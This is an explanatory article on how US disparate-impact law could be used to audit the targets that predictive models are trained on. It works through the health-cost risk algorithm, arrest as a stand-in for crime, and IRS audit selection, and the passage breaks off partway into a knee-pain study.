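# Using disparate-impact law to audit what AI systems are trained to predict

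## What is a proxy target, and what does disparate-impact law ask?

A proxy target is a recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict because there is no record of what its users actually want to know. For example, a hospital looking for its sickest patients has no direct record of how sick each one is, but it does have their bills. Disparate-impact law is the part of United States anti-discrimination law that covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. Courts developed it for diploma requirements and aptitude tests, decades before employers screened applicants with machine learning. The choice of a proxy target can raise the same concern, because it also looks neutral and can have very unequal effects.

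### How a model comes to have a target

In supervised prediction, a program learns from past cases where the answer is known and then estimates the answer for new ones. To build a tool that advises a parole board on whom to release, for example, a developer gathers records on several thousand people whom the board released in earlier years. Some of the records describe what the board knew at the time, such as age, number of prior convictions and home postcode, and these serve as the model's inputs, or features. Other records describe what happened afterwards. From these the developer has to choose one outcome for the model to predict, called the target, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years. The target's value for each person in the training data (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) is that person's label. Training adjusts the model to bring its estimates as close as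 possible to the labels. For a new prisoner, the model then produces a score, such as 0.3, which the board reads as a 30 percent chance of rearrest.

Developers often check such scores for calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average value of the target, whichever group they belong to. With T for the target, S for the score and G for the group, the condition for groups a and b is

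E[T | S = s, G = a] = E[T | S = s, G = b] for every score s.

If 1,000 Black and 1,000 white prisoners all score 0.3, and police later arrest 300 from each group, the tool is calibrated at that score. A stricter definition also requires the rearrest rate to equal the score, as it does here. This condition concerns only rearrest, but the board presumably cares whether the person will commit another crime. That is the intended outcome, the one that should drive the decision. Someone who commits a crime but isn't arrested gets a label of 0, and an innocent person who is arrested gets a label of 1. A calibrated score can therefore predict arrests reliably but crime poorly.

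In this tool, arrest is a proxy target. The postcode is a proxy feature, an input that stands in for something else. Where neighborhoods are segregated, a postcode carries information about race, so a model can sort people by race without being given anyone's race. Most legal writing on "proxy discrimination" concerns features, and the usual remedy of removing the suspect input does little about a proxy target. Without the postcode, the model still learns to predict arrest from the remaining inputs, and more data and a better algorithm would only make it better at doing so.

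### *Griggs*, *Wards Cove* and the 1991 Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It plainly covers disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of one of those traits. The Supreme Court did not settle whether it also covered neutral rules with unequal effects until *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971).

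Before Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Since 1955, the company had required a high school diploma for assignment to the other departments. On the day the Act took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black employees sued. In North Carolina in 1960, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

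The Court of Appeals saw no discriminatory purpose in the requirements and upheld them. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It did not dispute the finding on intent, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. It ruled against the company because the requirements had not been shown to relate to the work. A vice president testified that the company had adopted them because it judged that they would generally improve the workforce. Nobody had meaningfully studied whether they predicted performance, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions without diplomas. The Court held that an employer must show that a requirement with this kind of effect bears a "manifest relationship to the employment in question", and that tests must "measure the person for the job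 and not the person in the abstract".

Later decisions turned this reasoning into a three-part sequence, according to *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition. Under the last part, which came from *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), even a job-related test can be unlawful if another test would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect.

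In *Wards Cove Packing Company v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court changed who had to prove what. At two companies' salmon canneries in Alaska, mostly Filipino and Alaska Native workers held the unskilled jobs on the canning line, while mostly white workers held the other jobs, nearly all of them better paid. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an employer facing a proven disparity has only a burden of production, which means it must offer some evidence of a business justification. The workers kept the burden of persuasion, which means they had to convince the court. The majority also described the justification more loosely, saying that a practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable".

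Congress replied two years later. In the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, it found that the decision had weakened federal civil rights protections, and it stated its purpose of writing into law the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The resulting provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, sets out the test that still governs employment cases:

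1. The complaining party must demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" on a protected group.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it fails, it is liable.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by demonstrating an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

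Congress defined "demonstrates" in the *Title VII Statute* as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so an employer loses if the court is left undecided about its justification. Congress left other parts of *Wards Cove* in place. Workers must still trace the disparity to a particular practice, unless they can show that the elements of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", in which case a court may treat the whole process as one practice. On alternative practices, the U.S. Code refers to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

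Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", which matters when applying the test to something new. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out the same three steps but argued for a far lighter burden on employers. This was part of a wider federal withdrawal from the doctrine. Lending and housing statutes typically follow a similar sequence, although the Leadership Conference notes that the standards and burdens vary by statute and jurisdiction.

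### How large a gap counts

The usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out the four-fifths rule (EEOC, 1978). Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparate impact. If 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants pass a screen, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold. The test battery cited in *Griggs* had a ratio of about 0.10.

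Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged people in one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting program has made the candidate pool unusual. The Guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, though a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

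Statistical significance is the other common test. It calculates the probability that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if group membership had no bearing on selection. According to the Leadership Conference, courts typically look for a probability below 5 percent.

The four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance can disagree, usually because of sample size. Suppose an employer passes six of ten white applicants and four of ten Black applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.67, which is below four-fifths, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. If a program instead screens 10,000 applicants from each group and passes 50 percent of one and 48 percent of the other, the ratio is 0.96, but chance would produce such a gap only about once in 200 tries. Automated screening tends to involve large numbers of applicants,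 as in the second example. With enough applicants, nearly any difference is statistically significant, and it is harder to judge whether the difference is big enough to matter.

The choice of comparison group can matter more than either formula. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court rejected a comparison between the racial makeup of the cannery jobs and that of the better-paid jobs. It held that the proper comparison is generally between the people in the jobs at issue and the qualified people in the relevant labor market. This is sensible for jobs such as electrician and boat captain, where an outsider can check qualifications, but it creates a problem when auditing a proxy target. If an auditor counts people as qualified only when the target marks them as qualified, the comparison can't detect errors in the target and may no longer show a disparity.

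The same opinion repeated an earlier holding that racial balance in the final result, "the bottom line", does not excuse an employer from liability when a particular practice along the way has shut people out. A scoring tool at the first stage of hiring can therefore be challenged even if later interviews even out the numbers. The EEOC's Guidelines are more lenient about enforcement. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, agencies will not usually examine its parts.

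Proving a disparity is only the first stage of a disparate-impact case. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute over a promotion exam for firefighters, the Supreme Court described this stage as a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". Liability would depend on whether the exam was job related and whether an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative existed.

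### The three steps applied to a target

Set beside the facts of *Griggs*, the translation is fairly direct.

| Step | Duke Power's requirements | A model's target |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The diploma and tests kept out Black workers at a much higher rate | Predicting this quantity gives one group fewer favorable decisions |
| Justification | The company had no evidence that they related to job performance | The target tracks the intended outcome well enough to serve the decision |
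| Alternative | The Court had no need to consider one | Another target serves the same purpose with less disparity |

The business-necessity defense, in the middle row, works differently for a target than for most of what people challenge in a model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, illustrate the defense with a lender whose credit model predicts default with reasonable accuracy. Accuracy is a natural defense of a model's features but a weak defense of its target, because it measures how well the scores match the labels, not whether the labels are the right thing to predict. Duke Power could not have justified its aptitude test by showing that the test predicted scores on another aptitude test. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026)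 that the one question about any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

Evidence for the justification is also harder to get than evidence of the disparity. Anyone with the decisions and the applicants' group membership can compute selection rates as soon as a system is running, but data on outcomes is often late and incomplete. Laufer and colleagues point out that loan repayment can take years to observe, and that lenders may observe it only for the people who got a loan. A proxy target adds another difficulty, because even a full set of labels would record the proxy rather than the intended outcome.

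Technical researchers have mostly looked for an alternative model that predicts the same target about as accurately as the original, with a smaller gap between groups. Laufer and colleagues hold the target fixed for clarity, but they note that a plaintiff in a lawsuit could also argue that the target itself is flawed. Changing the target makes the comparison harder, because two models that predict different quantities have no shared measure of accuracy. Under the statute, the complaining party is responsible for looking for alternatives, but under the EEOC's Guidelines, an employer should also investigate suitable alternatives whenever it has to study a test's validity.

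Title VII governs employment, so it does not cover a parole board's risk tool. But an auditor can apply the same reasoning to any system that predicts a recorded stand-in. To find out whether the three steps are a workable standard for such systems, we need to test whether someone with realistic access to a system's records could use them to tell a defensible target from an indefensible one, and whether a second auditor would reach the same answer.

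## How can a model predict accurately and still be unfair?

A model can predict its target accurately and still be unfair if the target differs from the intended outcome by more in one group than in another. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), could trace the unfairness to the choice of target because they had data that outside researchers rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and the patients' later health.

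### Predicting cost to find the sickest patients

"High-risk care management" programs give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, these tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Ideally, a program would enroll the patients it could help most, but they are hard to predict, so health systems assume they are the sickest. Developers then need a measure of sickness, and many use spending. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of someone's needs, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

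The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. The academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

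Obermeyer and colleagues examined data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30 percent difference in mortality.

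To estimate how this affected enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The increase measures the size of the gap, but no real model could be expected to match it, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

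Comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed the harm to Black patients, which appears only in a comparison of equally sick people. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the cutoff, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule to these figures would find a disadvantage to white patients. At the first step of the legal test, an auditor of a proxy target may therefore need some evidence about the intended outcome just to show a disparity.

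Doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band, at that band's actual enrollment rate, would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

### Why equal costs hide unequal need

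The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was roughly calibrated across the two groups, by the definition in the previous section. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients.

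A little algebra shows why these facts lead to unequal treatment. Let N be a patient's need and C the cost of their care, and suppose that cost equals need multiplied by a rate k that depends on the group. Among people in group g with score s, average cost is then

E[C | S = s, G = g] = k_g × E[N | S = s, G = g].

If the score is calibrated to cost, the left-hand side is the same for groups a and b. It follows that

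E[N | S = s, G = b] / E[N | S = s, G = a] = k_a / k_b.

If one group has lower costs than another at the same level of need, its members will have greater needs on average than members of the other group with the same score. A score calibrated to cost for both groups therefore can't also be calibrated to need.

Suppose the health system spends $1,000 per unit of need in group A and $800 in group B. Among patients with the same predicted cost, those in group B then have 25 percent more need on average. At a predicted cost of $8,000, for example, patients average 8 units of need in group A and 10 in group B. If the program enrolls everyone at or above $8,000, it accepts a group A patient with 8.5 units of need, who costs $8,500, but excludes a sicker group B patient with 9 units, who costs $7,200. Even a perfect forecast of cost would leave this gap unchanged.

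A model can predict a proxy accurately and still be unfair if the proxy relates differently to the intended outcome in different groups. The resulting difference in error between groups is called label-choice bias. For example, when health spending is the proxy for need, the bias arises if one group costs less at the same level of need. Real spending doesn't rise in exact proportion to illness, but the bias doesn't depend on that.

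Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why Black patients cost less. Poverty makes it harder to use care, even with insurance, because of transportation, work and child care. Discrimination and distrust of the health system can also reduce the care that patients seek or receive. Black patients also had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. An auditor can establish that cost understates need without settling which cause matters most.

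### Why the usual checks pass

Accuracy tests treat the labels as correct, so they can't reveal a badly chosen target. Fairness checks that use the same labels have the same weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) notes that a model can appear to satisfy a fairness metric when the metric has "inherited the biases of the outcome".

Changing a model to pass a check it failed can make it less fair. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained cost models on a synthetic dataset released by Obermeyer's team. Their first model excluded race, and white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. A developer who saw only the cost data might try to correct this by adding race as an input. When the researchers did so, costs evened out at the 55th percentile, the cutoff they examined, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

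Suppose two patients, one from each group in the earlier example, each have 10 units of need. If the groups are the same size and the model sees only medical conditions, it predicts costs of about $9,000 for both patients. Both predictions are wrong, but the patients are ranked equally, as they should be given their equal need. If the model also sees which group each patient belongs to, it correctly predicts $10,000 for the patient in group A and $8,000 for the patient in group B, but the patient in group B then gets lower priority despite having the same need.

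Adding race can also help a group rather than harm it, when the errors are in an input and the label is accurate. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examined a risk score in a setting where the records captured family history less completely for Black patients. Without race, the score underestimated their risk. Adding race improved its calibration and raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent.

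Mhasawade and colleagues' method for detecting a biased target requires at least one other measure of the intended outcome that relates to that outcome in the same way in each group. They assume that the count of chronic conditions is such a measure in the hospital data, and they leave open how to identify a biased target without one. In their simulations, a noisy measure showed a smaller gap than a precise one, so finding little or no gap with poor data is weak evidence that the target is unbiased.

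*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a check that does not require observing the intended outcome. It tests whether a model's scores predict acceptable outcomes better than they predict something they should not, such as race. In one example, a model trained to predict law students' first-year grades failed the test for race. The test could catch a model that mostly sorts people by group, but it would probably have missed the problem with the cost algorithm. That algorithm's scores tracked spending closely but revealed little about race, since Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' was at the 50th.

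### What happened when the target changed

To test whether the target was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data without using race, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospitalizations, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

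| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The Black share of the high-risk group varied much more, nearly doubling from the total-cost model to the chronic-conditions model. This is stronger evidence about the target's effect than the original comparison, because the data, inputs and training method stayed the same. It also gives a more realistic idea of what retraining could achieve than the simulated figure of 46.5 percent.

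The researchers then contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction.

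Later accounts sometimes simplify this result. *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias* (2021), in which the health care quality organization NCQA summarizes a talk by Obermeyer, describes the model as retrained "to predict health", although the new target still included cost. The 84 percent figure is a reduction in excess illness at equal scores, not a change in enrollment. When the study appeared, the developer and the researchers were still working toward a version for use in practice.

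### When more data makes predictions worse

A developer who can't replace a biased label can make the problem worse by adding more information about each person to compensate, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Their main example is using arrest as a stand-in for crime.

Arrests depend on policing as well as behavior. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research by Beckett and colleagues in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. They also cite Cai and colleagues, who used mobile phone movement to estimate how often drivers sped and found that ticketing still varied by neighborhood after accounting for speeding.

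Suppose two people each have two past arrests. The first lives where police make one arrest for every two offenses, and the second where they make one for every five, so the first has probably committed about 4 offenses and the second about 10. If each person's offending then moves halfway toward an average of 6, we would expect 5 new offenses and 2.5 arrests for the first person, and 8 new offenses and 1.6 arrests for the second. A model given only past arrests scores them the same. If the developer adds neighborhood as an input, the model correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and so ranks the less active offender as the greater risk.

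The general result compares a simple model, which predicts the proxy target Y′ from features X, with a complex one that also uses features Z. Let Ŷ_X and Ŷ_XZ be the best possible predictions of Y′ in each case, and let Y be the intended outcome. Adding Z changes the average squared error on Y by

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)].

The term in parentheses is the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The extra features, Z, help predict the intended outcome, Y, only if the last term outweighs this improvement. That requires the complex model's predictions to rise enough with Y among people with the same X. If the predictions are unrelated to Y among these people, or fall as Y rises, adding Z makes predictions of Y worse whenever it changes them. Even features related to Y can do harm if that relationship is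 weak and their relationship to the proxy is strong.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models using data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Nobody has a full record of who reoffended, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted the simulated reoffending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. The fuller model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data alone can't settle which assumption is right, so this example shows only that a feature could do harm.

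For a more direct test, the researchers used the synthetic version of the hospital dataset to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic variables. At every program size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. Past spending may help explain why the commercial algorithm was so well calibrated to cost without using race, since a patient's earlier bills already reflect unequal access to care.

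In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,112 applications to a master's program. They treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average. Some models used embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text), some used 396 criteria that the researchers had drawn up with admissions staff, and some used both. The models that used embeddings, with or without the criteria, predicted the biased scores better than the models that used only the criteria, but they predicted the original scores worse.

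The embeddings contained a lot of information about gender. Given a random man and woman, a model could use them to tell which was which 99.6 percent of the time, and 81.3 percent of the time after the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues. With the 396 criteria, a model could do so 61.7 percent of the time. When the bias was largest, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants ranked by the embedding model.

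This suggests that choosing inputs carefully can limit the damage from a biased label, although the researchers had created the bias themselves and knew its form. In another test, they biased the labels toward applicants with economics, business and engineering degrees, most of whom were men. The quality of the admitted class fell even with the 396 criteria, because the criteria included the favored subjects.

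### Badly measured labels and badly chosen ones

A badly measured label records the right quantity with errors, while a badly chosen label records something other than the intended outcome, even if it does so perfectly. Better records or a correction for the errors can fix bad measurement, but a badly chosen label has to be replaced.

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review of seven kinds of health algorithm by Coots, Linn and colleagues, gives examples that fit each description. A developer who wants to predict diabetes could record who has it by asking people whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them. This would miss undiagnosed cases, probably more of them in groups with less access to care. Blood tests would make the record more accurate. In contrast, the Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for guiding heart treatment, predicted coronary heart disease but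 left out heart failure, which is more common among Black people. Perfect records of coronary heart disease would not have fixed this. Researchers later developed a model that covered more conditions.

Medical spending is a badly chosen label for need, because it would be a poor measure even if every bill were correct. Arrest is harder to classify. Arrest records measure crime badly, but they may measure rearrest almost perfectly. If a developer claims to predict only rearrest, the fault lies in using rearrest to judge how dangerous someone is. A developer could therefore make a label look more accurate just by renaming the target. To prevent this, an audit has to start from what the decision is supposed to be based on.

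Not every measurement error creates a bias between groups. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if a label differs from the intended outcome only by independent random noise, more information still generally improves predictions. Errors are harmful when they vary with group membership or with the model's inputs. Coston cites work by Fogliato and colleagues suggesting that arrest has this problem, because its validity as a proxy for offending differs by race.

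Coston points out that when a model fails her test even with plenty of data, the problem may be the training label or the prediction task itself. If a model trained on a different label passes, the task may be sound and the original label a poor choice. Sometimes no available label produces a model that passes, and the developer may then have to ask whether the decision is suited to prediction at all.

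### What later work has confirmed and whether cost is still in use

The central finding has held up well. Coots and colleagues, who are skeptical of many other claims of bias in health algorithms, agree that a model that accurately predicts cost will allocate care unfairly. They argue more generally that unequal selection or error rates are often poor evidence of unfairness, because groups can differ in underlying risk, and that forcing the rates to match can harm patients in every group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared the same three targets using a metric of how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed significantly between Black and white patients when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed under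 all three targets.

Zanger-Tishler's and Mhasawade's teams both reanalyzed synthetic data modeled on the original hospital's records, so their studies do not count as independent confirmation. The developer's national analysis is better evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital.

The right target is also debatable. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice because the program aimed partly to save money, though they note that such programs do not reduce costs overall. A count of chronic conditions is imperfect too, because it depends partly on diagnoses, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that people with poor access to care are underdiagnosed in medical data. If Black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed, Obermeyer and colleagues may have understated the gap. Neither cost nor illness directly measures how much a patient would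 gain from the program.

The study prompted a response from New York regulators, and Obermeyer and colleagues at the University of Chicago later wrote the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organizations that use algorithms. How much practice has changed is less clear. In 2019, predicting cost was the industry norm, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they did it. Coots and colleagues still call predicting future medical expenses "a common strategy" for care management, but they cite the 2019 study as their source. Some health systems probably still use cost-based scores for this purpose, but there appears to be no public count of how many did so in 2025 or 2026.

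Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, also uses predicted spending to set its payments to private health plans. Cost is much closer to the intended outcome here, because the payments are supposed to cover the cost of patients' care. Even so, basing future payments on past spending can perpetuate old inequalities. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* proposes adjusting the spending targets to make the payments fairer.

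## What have audits outside health spending found about target choice?

Researchers have examined prediction targets in tax enforcement, medical imaging, child protection and job advertising. The strongest evidence comes from tax enforcement, because the government had already checked a random sample of returns almost line by line, and researchers could use that sample to see how the results would have changed with a different target. In the other fields, researchers had weaker evidence about the intended outcome or did not compare two targets on the same cases.

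### Which tax returns to audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, does not collect data on taxpayers' race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Their team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, used about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

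They first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood. The method assumes that these three clues are independent among people of the same race, so their effects on the odds can be multiplied. Suppose 12 percent of taxpayers are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. If a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighborhood four times, the odds rise 24-fold to about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77 percent.

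Using probabilities in place of race introduces errors, so the researchers calculated the gap in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a probability of 0.77 as 77 percent of a Black taxpayer and 23 percent of a non-Black one. The other fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises, then compares the line's value at 1 with its value at 0. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audits a return, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, b be the estimated probability and D be the true gap. With enough data, the two methods give

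D_weighted = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

D_line = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers confirmed that both were positive among about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

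The estimates of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Under the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others. The four-fifths rule would not flag this gap, because it compares the rates at which groups receive the favorable result. About 98.8 percent of Black taxpayers and 99.6 percent of others were not audited, a ratio of 0.99.

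Differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants of the earned income tax credit (EITC) accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the gap. The credit supports low- and middle-income workers, and the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people. These audits can cause hardship because the IRS usually holds back the refund until the audit is finished.

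A computer program selects most of the claimants' returns that are audited, without using race. It is designed to find refundable credits that people were not entitled to. Claimants can also underpay by hiding income, so overclaimed credits are only part of what they owe. If the purpose of an audit is to recover unpaid tax, the program has the wrong target. The IRS might reply that the federal government has designated these credits a priority for reducing improper payments, but Congress does not require the agency to put them ahead of other unpaid tax.

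Ordinary audits can't show what a different target would have found, because they don't cover the returns that the IRS chose not to audit. Elzayn and colleagues therefore used 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014 as an independent measure. They used the EITC claimants in this sample to simulate auditing 1.45 percent of claimants, the actual rate in 2014, under each target. In the rows marked "predicted" below, a model chose the returns using roughly the information available to the IRS. The rows marked "true" assume that the IRS knew in advance what each audit would find. This is impossible in practice, but it separates the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors.

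| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap. The claimants who underpaid the most were disproportionately non-Black, and they typically had substantial business income but reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. Black claimants more often made mistakes about children. Examiners disallowed at least one dependent on 27 percent of their returns, compared with 16 percent of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are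 lower among Black Americans. A mistake about a child can cost the government a large credit, but that credit is capped, and the amount of income a person can hide is not.

The new target also found more unpaid tax per return. The returns it selected had an average underpayment of $10,164, compared with $5,952 for those selected by predicted credit overclaims. But the share of selected returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent, and these cost the IRS about $370 each to examine, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but with a fixed number of examiners the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants. When the researchers held the share of business returns constant, the Black share of audits rose, but stayed below its actual level.

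The target explains only part of the gap. The actual gap was almost 2 percentage points, and even perfect knowledge of credit overclaims would leave about 1.1 points because of real differences in how often and by how much people overclaim. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer can claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father. The IRS could therefore probably narrow the gap somewhat without changing its target. The model that predicted total underpayment erred in the other direction, selecting fewer Black claimants than a perfect forecast would have.

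Choosing a target also means choosing whether to predict a yes-or-no outcome or an amount. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported. It found that predicting how many dollars a person underpaid shifted audits toward people with high incomes and raised more revenue. The choice between these two targets did not explain the racial gap in audits among EITC claimants. The kind of underpayment the model predicted mattered more.

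### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the grades can affect who is offered treatments such as knee replacement. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades might miss something inside it. To find out, Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021).

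*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, gives the details of the study. The participants were 45 to 79 years old and either had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. The target was a pain score from a standard questionnaire. They defined the racial disparity as the difference in average pain that remained after adjusting for severity, which is β in the equation

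pain = α + β × group + γ × severity.

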